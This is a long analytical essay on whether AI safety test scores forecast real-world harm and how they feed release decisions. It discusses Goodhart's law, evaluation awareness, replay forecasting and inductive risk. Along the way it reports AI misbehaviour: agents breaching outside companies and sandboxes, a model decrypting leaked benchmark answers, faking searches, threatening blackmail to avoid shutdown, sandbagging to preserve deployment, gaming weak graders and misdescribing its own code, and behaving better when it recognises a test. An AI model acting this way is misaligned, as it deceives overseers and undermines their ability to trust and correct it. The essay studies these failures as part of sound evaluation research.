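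| Kind of request | Refused in testing | Requests per million | Not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,000 |

(Yu and colleagues report different results for the last two rows, but those do not follow from their formula.) The model refuses sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, but it would answer about six times as many sexual requests because people make them more often. A developer that looked only at refusal rates would conclude that violent requests were the bigger problem.

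Exposure also depends on how popular a product is. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that in scenarios involving a suicide attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below a good standard in 12.5% of cases. But they estimate that the potential harm from the OpenAI model is about 14 times as large, mainly because they put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. They intend such estimates for comparing models and setting priorities, not for counting teenagers who have come to harm.

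Estimating harm takes still more guesswork. For another OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, Yu and colleagues start from a failure rate of 0.6% on copyright requests. They multiply it by the share of queries that are relevant attacks (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit (0.2%), the number of queries a medium-sized platform receives each year (3.6 million) and the average damages ($31,591). The result is roughly $10,000 a year. Only the failure rate comes from the benchmark, and the same percentage error in any of the other four numbers would change the result just as much.

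### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A model that refuses a prompt once may still comply on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this fact to get information from tests in which no harmful behaviour appeared. For each prompt, they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply will show the harmful behaviour. They can sample many replies and count the harmful ones or, with less computation, calculate the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer.

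Small probabilities add up over many conversations. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A million prompts that each work once in a million attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful reply.

Much of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, which a small test probably won't include. Jones and colleagues estimate how bad those prompts are by extrapolation. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. According to a result in the statistics of extreme events, which holds for many kinds of data, −log Q(n) should shrink by about the same proportion every time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 elicits the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst in 1,000 elicits it once in 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q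 has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. It should fall by another quarter to 2.25 for 10,000 prompts, and again to 1.69 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore elicit the behaviour about once in 49 attempts. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest results in the test.

Researchers tested a forecasting method on several Claude models, using prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, which went down to 100 prompts, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that used the average and spread of all the prompts. A factor of ten is still a large error, since if the forecast is one in 49, the true value might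 be anywhere from about one in five to one in 490.

Jones and colleagues did not check their forecasts against a real release. Another language model generated both the test prompts and the prompts used to simulate requests after release. Real attackers change their approach when they see what works, and companies receive billions of requests a day, far more than the researchers could simulate.

Sampling replies at random is impractical when the failure rate lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to reliably forecast the worst risks in the other 70%. Searching for prompts that make a model fail shows how it fails, but not how often. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in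 Black-Box Language Models* (2026) combines such a search with an estimate of how likely the failure is, but the estimate still depends on which prompts someone chooses to represent normal use.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct test of premise 2 is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each off after a user message, and had the next model write the reply. A third model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about using a tool. The share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4,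 the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model came out.

Replay predicted changes in misbehaviour better than OpenAI's benchmark of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The benchmark did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This counts against premise 2, because companies report tests like the benchmark when they release a model. The comparison is small, though, because the benchmark covers only the nine forbidden-content categories out of 20.

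Replay's estimates of the rates themselves were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecast that rates will stay the same as the previous model's could also produce a high correlation. Williams and colleagues compared replay with that forecast. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but no more accurate overall, so the previous model's rates already provided most of the information. Replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9.

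The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause was a mismatch between the replay software and the live product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Unlike fixed benchmarks, replay can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, when nobody was testing for it, and the researchers later found that auditing replayed conversations would have revealed it before release.

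The forecasts cover only some of the models' use. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, programmers who build on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let the company train on their data. They also acknowledge that a million replayed conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

The study also uses the same grader to judge behaviour before and after release. If the grader misses a kind of dangerous advice in the replayed conversations, it will probably miss it in the real ones too, and the forecast will still look accurate. The study links one measure of misbehaviour to a later one, as premise 2 requires, but it does not follow what happened to the users, so it does not show how much harm resulted.

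No human experts made forecasts either, so the contest Meehl described has yet to take place for AI models. Chan proposed something close to it in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, when GPT-4 was a leading model. A regulator would ask a developer to predict the results of tests it had not yet run, and would demand more testing if the predictions were little better than chance. Chan suggested comparing the developer's predictions with those of people who knew only basic facts about the model, such as its size, to see whether the developer's inside knowledge helped.

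Outsiders can attempt replay with public data, but their forecasts are less accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratories usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose to a factor of 2.44, and 64% of the predictions about which of two models would behave better were correct.

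### Agents that reached real systems

Agents are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. They are harder to replay than chatbots because each action changes what the agent encounters next. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They used records of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, and gave the simulator the original code and examples of real responses. A model used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones did no better than guessing.

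In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during an evaluation of their hacking skills, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The replay forecasts covered replies to ChatGPT users, so these breaches don't show that the forecasts were wrong. The hacking evaluations tested what the agents could do inside an environment that was meant to be sealed. A high score on such a test doesn't indicate whether an agent will stay inside or whether the seal will hold.

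Only two of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed were designed to find unforeseen risks, such as those that emerge when several models interact.

The incidents are hard to turn into a failure rate. Agents that share a model, a task and a faulty environment aren't independent, so a break-in by many of them at once is closer to one failure than to hundreds. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many earlier tests gave agents a real chance to get out. But by Kaur's reasoning, a single failure of a rare kind can outweigh a long run of clean results, and it proves that the failure is possible, which clean results can't rule out. The harm also came before any release decision, so to prevent it, the companies would have needed to forecast what the agents might do during the test itself.

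## What happens to a score once it is trained on or recognised

Premise 3 is that the link between a score and later behaviour survives when people use the score to make decisions. Parole tables mostly met this condition, because a prisoner couldn't change his age or past offences to influence the board. But developers can change a model, and often do in response to its test results. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

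### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". At about the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions about society, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the processes it was supposed to monitor. Goodhart worried that the indicator would stop being informative, while Campbell thought the activity itself would suffer too. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version in 1997, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

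*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for each rat's tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go, so that they would breed and provide more tails.

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. In the *regressional* mechanism, the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so anyone who selects for the measure also selects for the difference between the two. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Similarly, a developer that releases whichever version of a model scored highest on a refusal test will tend to pick one that was good at refusing and lucky in which questions it was asked.

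In the *extremal* variant, the relationship between measure and goal changes at extreme values. Among ordinary chatbots, those that refuse more of the harmful requests in a test may well be safer. But a chatbot trained so hard to refuse that it won't discuss drugs at all will turn away a parent whose child has swallowed some pills. *Embedded Agency* says this kind of failure is hard to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

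The *causal* variant arises when the measure and the goal tend to go together but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Chatbots that give sound medical advice may also tend to add disclaimers. Teaching a chatbot to add disclaimers won't make its advice sounder, but the advice will then pass under AILuminate's standard.

In the *adversarial* variant, someone games the measure. This could be a developer that trains on the test questions or the model itself. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, whose answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers, which takes skill, but not the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more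 capable* reports a similar account from OpenAI, in which the agents that broke into another company in 2026 had become focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to get its solutions.

### Why the top scorer disappoints

The regressional variant needs no cheating, only noise. Suppose a model's score S is its true safety T plus noise N:

S = T + N

Measure everything from the average model, so that T and N both average zero, and suppose they are independent and follow the same bell curve with a variance of 1. Now take a model that scores 2. Since T and N have the same distribution, neither is more likely than the other to account for the two points, so on average each contributes one. The model is 2 points above average on the test, but its expected safety is only 1 point above average. If the variances differ, the formula is

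E(T | S = s) = s × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(N))

The error matters most when a developer compares the score with a fixed standard. If a model needs a true safety of 2 to be fit for release, one that scores exactly 2 has only about an 8% chance of meeting that standard.

The gap between the chosen model's score and its true safety also grows with the number of candidates. A developer that makes ten versions of a model and picks the highest scorer will, on average, pick one with a score of about 2.2 and a true safety of about 1.1. With a hundred versions, these figures rise to about 3.5 and 1.8. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse. The top scorer is still the best choice on this evidence.

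*Embedded Agency* considers regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to deal with, since one can correct for it with Bayes' theorem. Here that means halving the score. But the correct fraction depends on how noisy the test is, and measuring that requires other evidence of how safe the models are. Rerunning the test with new questions helps only with the noise that comes from the choice of questions. If the marking system overrates polite refusals, a model that refuses politely will benefit every time.

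Halving also relies on very large errors being as rare as the bell curve implies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how common such errors are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

To see how this can happen, suppose that something goes badly wrong in one test in a hundred, such as a leak of the answers, and that the noise then has ten times its usual spread. The expected safety becomes:

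| Score | Expected true safety |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.1 |

Up to a score of about 4, a higher score indicates a safer model. Above that, a higher score is more likely to come from a faulty test than from a safer model, and a model that scores 6 is probably less safe than one that scores 4. A rule that releases every model above some cutoff below 4 would release both, while a reviewer who knows that no earlier model has scored above 3 would check the test first.

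### Training that moves only the score

Training can raise a score without making a model safer. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 medical questions, and the marking system fails every answer without a disclaimer. At first, 300 answers have no disclaimer, and 50 of the 1,000 recommend a dangerous dose. The developer then trains the chatbot to end every medical answer with a disclaimer. The pass rate rises from 70% to 100%, but 50 answers still recommend a dangerous dose. Halving the improvement to correct for noise would still leave a 15-point gain, even though the answers are no safer, because the halving rule applies to models that nobody had trained for the test.

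A developer may fit a model to a test without noticing. Developers usually test a model, fix whatever failed and test it again, so the test guides the training even if the model never sees its questions. Each round works like choosing among versions by their scores, so the final score partly reflects how well the fixes suited that test.

Leaked questions are a more obvious problem. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claims that there is little significant risk from contamination or Goodhart's law, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the same risks. The company later gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it whether the company's next draft risk assessment was faithful to them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, in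 the resulting review, the model called the section candid but made several criticisms, which Anthropic published. One was that a mechanism for excluding data from training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic was aware of the risk and still failed to prevent the leaks, though this doesn't show how much any score rose as a result.

### Safetywashing

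A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress, and they try to measure how easily this could happen.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of results that varied most between models. This sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. They repeated the comparison with the amount of computing used in training, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the models.

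Many of the safety benchmarks followed capability closely. Two of them measured "alignment" by how well a model's replies pleased people, or pleased another model that stood in for people:

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.62 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low. A company could therefore improve its MT-Bench result by training a larger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on alignment. Ren and colleagues also found it difficult to predict which benchmarks would be separate from capability, and recommended that designers measure and report each benchmark's correlation with capability.

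An improvement in safety can be real even if the safety score correlates highly with capability. A patient who gets the right dose benefits whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but add that these systems could do more harm if people use them maliciously. If a safety score mostly tracks capability, the model that could do the most damage may get the best score. A low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than capability, not that it is a good benchmark.

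The models in the study are now very old, and later work suggests that the problem affects some benchmarks more than others. Desai and colleagues found that scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, track reasoning, which fits the 2024 findings. But their results for tests of needless refusal show that a safety benchmark can measure something separate from ability.

Greater capability can also make good safety results less convincing. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic acknowledges that the model's improved abilities weaken some of the company's arguments that it is unlikely to be dangerously misaligned, but maintains that it still had more than enough evidence for its conclusions.

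### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, compares it to the Hawthorne effect, in which people act differently because they know researchers are observing them. A safety score is based on what the model does during the test, so a model that recognises the test could change its score by acting differently. By contrast, a prisoner who puts on a good show at a parole interview doesn't alter the record from which a clerk calculates his score.

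How much this distorts the score depends on how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it treats as real and in 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the test conversations, the measured rate will be 0.55%, a little over half the real rate. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate will be 0.19%, about a fifth of the real rate. If the model behaves the same way in both situations, recognising tests doesn't distort the score.

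The simplest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to count how often it mentions this in its replies or in the reasoning it writes beforehand. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), which summarises the views of Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, gives a rate of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. These counts can change for superficial reasons. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such comments than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated audit, but according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the subject, Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in their phrasing. The counts also miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

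Anthropic therefore looks for signs of awareness inside the model as well. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method from the system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from the audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the investigator found no sign of awareness, and 2 to 5 means the signs were weak or unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice.

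By this measure, awareness affected 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, more often voiced suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

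The same report shows why the increase matters. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that a model is not supposed to leave, and recorded how often each model used files or credentials from outside it.

| Model | Transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice | Scenarios in which the model went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |
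| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |

The newer Mythos model seems better at spotting tests, so the fall from 21% to 3.1% between the two Mythos models may overstate the improvement. Test awareness is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 have almost the same awareness score but very different sandbox results. However, the awareness and sandbox columns come from different tests, and a model may recognise one more easily than the other.

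Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Kumari reports that Anthropic also called its ways of measuring this awareness imperfect and said that its models may understand how it monitors them better than its researchers think. If so, behavioural tests provide weaker evidence that the models are safe.

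### Does recognition change behaviour?

cheema's main criticism is that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The 43% figure counts transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice, but not whether the choice was more cautious than it would otherwise have been. cheema also finds the wording confusing and the disclosure incomplete, so even the prevalence is uncertain. What developers should aim for, on this view, is "evaluation invariance", meaning that a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes someone is testing it. Anthropic asks for this in Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave.

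The evidence about this effect is better for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo tested it before release and could not rule out that its low rates of deception were partly due to awareness of being tested. Anthropic later studied this directly in an experiment described in The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*. Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that the executive about to shut it down was hiding an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail, but internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it answered. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, it sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

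Suppressing a pattern inside a model is crude and could impair the model's judgement in other ways. Anthropic found that similar suppression made another Claude model talk less about being tested but had little effect on its misbehaviour, so the effect evidently has to be measured separately for each model.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the outside tester peralice (2026) used a simpler method. peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this result comes from a single environment that looked artificial even without the added line.

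Fable 5.2 also did very well on peralice's unfinished benchmark of such temptations, cheating in about 10% of attempts overall, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task whose marking had exploitable flaws, it exploited them. peralice's impression is that outside recognisable traps, Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak marking about as much as Opus 5.5. If that is right, the benchmark score improved by a factor of three while the behaviour it was supposed to represent hardly improved, which premise 3 rules out.

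Models that recognise a test don't always behave well. When Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model described scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps that invite misconduct. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that it still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to preserve its deployment.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, affects tests of ability too. Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that a model could sandbag a test of dangerous capabilities, on someone's instructions or by its own choice, which might make its release more likely or reduce the monitoring it faces. If it did, a low score on a test of weapons knowledge would not show that the model lacks that knowledge.

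Good behaviour in a test the model has recognised is little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Bad behaviour is still a warning, although a model may also behave worse in a situation it regards as fictional. Test awareness therefore weakens the case for releasing a model because of a good score more than the case for blocking release because of a bad one.

### Protecting the tests, and replacing them with people

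Defenders of scores can argue for better tests, which would solve some of these problems. Developers can deal with memorised answers by keeping questions secret and replacing them regularly, and the rebuilt ImageNet test showed that rankings can survive such a change. But new questions won't expose the chatbot that adds a disclaimer to everything, because it will add one to those answers too. They also make comparisons harder, since a model's score may rise because the new questions are easier.

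A developer can also keep its release tests separate from the ones it uses in training. Doing this properly means keeping the questions out of the training data and the results away from the people who adjust the model. Otherwise, repeated testing and fixing gradually turns the release test into another training test. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes also removing information about specific evaluations and oversight methods from the text developers first train a model on. Cam acknowledges that the case relies heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and says that experiments are under way.

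The most direct response to test awareness is to make tests more realistic. Kumari reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on records of real internal use and supports them with realistic infrastructure. OpenAI's replay of real conversations has a similar advantage, since the users who wrote the messages weren't testing anything. But if researchers measure realism by how rarely a model mentions a test, they may end up with a model that recognises tests just as often but mentions them less. Hobbhahn warns that attempted solutions risk hiding awareness without reducing it. Anthropic therefore intends to keep using other evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models after release.

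Using expert reviewers instead doesn't avoid the problem. A model that recognises an automated test may also recognise a human tester, and developers can learn what impresses a reviewer as easily as what raises a score. Ren and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena, which relies on human votes, was among the benchmarks that tracked capability. Reviewers can also believe a model's false account of its work. When an automatic marker flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice skimmed them and concluded from the model's explanations that the marker was faulty. A closer look showed that the marker was right and the model had misdescribed its code.

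The automatic marker did better there because the explanation didn't affect its marking, and peralice found the truth by checking the code, which the explanation couldn't change. Unlike a fixed test, reviewers can ask a question nobody has trained the model to answer, but they lose this advantage if they ask every model the same questions.

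## Turning a forecast into a release decision

Premise 4 is that the decision follows from the forecast without a further value judgement. Suppose developers have solved every problem described so far. Their benchmark measures the right thing, nobody has trained a model to pass it, models can't recognise it, and it gives the exact probability that a model will cause serious harm if released. If that probability is 5% for a new model, the developer still has to decide whether 5% is too high.

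### What each mistake costs

A developer can make two mistakes. It can withhold a model that would have been safe, at a cost A, or release one that turns out to be harmful, at a cost B. Let p be the probability that the model is harmful. Releasing it then has an expected cost of pB, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)A. Withholding is the cheaper choice when

pB > (1 − p)A, or p > A/(A + B)

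The table applies this to the model with a 5% chance of causing harm.

| Cost of a harmful release | Withhold if p is above | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 9A | 10% | 0.45A | 0.95A |
| B = 19A | 5% | 0.95A | 0.95A |
| B = 99A | 1% | 4.95A | 0.95A |

Given the same forecast, a developer who thinks a harmful release is nine times as bad as a needless delay should release this model, while one who thinks it is 99 times as bad should withhold it.

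Testing the model cannot determine A or B. Research can help estimate parts of them, such as how much revenue a delay would lose or how many people an attack might injure. But someone has to decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid one injury, and whose losses count. Suppose withholding a safe model would cost the company $10 million, and a harmful release would cost it $90 million in damages and lost customers. Counting only its own losses, the company should tolerate a risk of up to 10%. If it also counts losses of $20 million to users who would go without the model and $2,880 million to victims of a harmful release, A becomes $30 million, B becomes $2,970 million, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 1%.

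Lending decisions have the same structure. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) points out that a bank's decision depends on the interest rate and the bank's strategy as well as the chance of repayment. If a bank loses the whole sum when a borrower defaults, a one-year loan at 5% interest makes money on average only if the chance of default is below about 4.8%. At 20% interest, the limit is about 16.7%. A bank lending to applicants with a 10% chance of default would therefore lose money on average at 5% interest but make money at 20%.

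Developers can also release a model with restrictions. Suppose that B is 19A, and that a restricted release would lose a fifth of the benefit of a safe model but prevent three quarters of the harm from a dangerous one. Its expected loss is 0.2A(1 − p) + 4.75Ap. This is the lowest of the three options when p is between about 1.4% and 14.4%. Full release is better below that range, and withholding is better above it. At 5%, the expected loss is 0.43A for restricted release and 0.95A for each of the other two. This is one reason developers so often release a worrying model with extra safeguards. The same estimate of risk can justify full release, restricted release or withholding, depending on how much harm the restrictions prevent and how much benefit they remove.

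How much to test also depends on these costs. A further test that could show for certain whether the model is harmful would be worth up to 0.45A to the developer in the first row of the table and up to 0.95A to the developer in the last row.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Philosophers of science use the term inductive risk for the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. Richard Rudner gave the best-known argument about it in his 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*:

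1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis about the world completely certain.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as part of their job, make value judgements.

Rudner compared the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We would want to be much surer about the drug. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that testing the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

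If Rudner is right, a tester who reports that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon has already judged how bad it would be to be wrong. Whoever approves the release should ask what standard of evidence the tester used, because a standard that is fine for a claim about the model's spelling may be far too low for a claim about weapons.

Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise in 1956, arguing that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to act on it. His main reason was that people use the same hypothesis for different purposes. We might want to be surer that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus if it is for children than if it is for animals, so no single verdict of "accepted" suits both uses. Nor does a single verdict of "safe" suit every use of a model, because one customer may want it as a spelling tutor and another may want it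 to run a chemical plant. On Jeffrey's view, evaluators should report the 5%, and those who approve releases should supply A and B.

Scantamburlo and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour between a "prediction-modeler" and a "decision-maker", who often work in different departments or companies. The modeler is responsible for making a meaningful and robust prediction, and for giving the decision-maker whatever else they need to meet ethical requirements such as fairness between groups. The decision-maker is responsible for the decision and its consequences.

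METR (2026), a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. It collected evidence on how much the model might speed up AI research, but said it was not verifying whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in the company's policies.

Rudner had anticipated this sort of reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports a probability of 5%, and so must again decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it. A person can be fairly confident that it will rain without having a view about exactly how confident they are.

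That seems right about belief, but evaluators have to write something down. Suppose a tester is torn between 2% and 8%, and the company withholds any model with a risk above 5%. The company will release the model if the tester writes 2% but not if the tester writes 8%. A tester who knows this can hardly avoid considering the consequences of being wrong when choosing a figure. Reporting the whole range avoids the choice, but then the company's rule doesn't determine whether to release the model.

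### Values in the choice of method

Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that scientists face inductive risk long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists examined slides of rat livers from one study to identify tumours. Experts who later re-examined the slides came to different totals, because some were hard to classify. Calling a doubtful slide a tumour makes the chemical look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while calling it healthy may leave people exposed. Scientists face the same trade-off when they choose a level of statistical significance or a model of how risk changes at low doses.

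People who mark AI tests also have to judge borderline cases. Suppose that 4 of 1,000 replies are clearly harmful and another 16 are borderline. The failure rate is 0.4% if the borderline replies pass and 2% if they fail. If past experience suggests multiplying the failure rate by five to get the probability of serious harm, the forecast is 2% or 10%. When B is 19A, a 2% forecast favours release and a 10% forecast favours withholding. Someone who sees only the final figure won't know that it depended on how the 16 borderline replies were marked.

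In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, partly because of what its staff had said in a survey about using the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing response as negative. The miscount may have been a simple slip, but it favoured the company, and one answer can change the result of a small survey. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the evidence in the company's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

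For Douglas, then, evaluators can't leave values entirely to the people who approve releases. They should consider the consequences of error whenever the evidence leaves them a choice of method, and be open about doing so. In her view, values help decide how much evidence is enough but aren't evidence themselves, so evaluators may not adjust results to suit their preferences.

Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) argues that scientists can keep their reports value-free by hedging. A scientist who isn't sure of a claim can weaken it by giving a range, stating an assumption or saying only that something is possible, until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. The tester in the example could report that the failure rate is 0.4% if borderline replies pass and 2% if they fail, without deciding which error is worse. The people who approve the release must then decide how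 to treat the borderline replies, as well as supply A and B.

This is good advice for evaluators, but hard to follow completely. An evaluation with ten choices of method, each with two reasonable options, has 1,024 possible results. Nobody will read them all, so the tester has to pick a few, and that choice can favour release or delay. Katie Steele made a related point in 2012 about scientists who advise governments and must fit their beliefs into a few standard phrases. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic in August raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A 2% probability of harm could reasonably be called low, but someone who thinks a harmful release is 99 times as bad as a needless delay would want to delay at anything above 1%.

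None of the four philosophers supports premise 4. Rudner and Douglas think evaluators make value judgements too. Jeffrey and Betz want evaluators to avoid value judgements, but only so that someone else can make them properly.

### Anthropic's factor of 2

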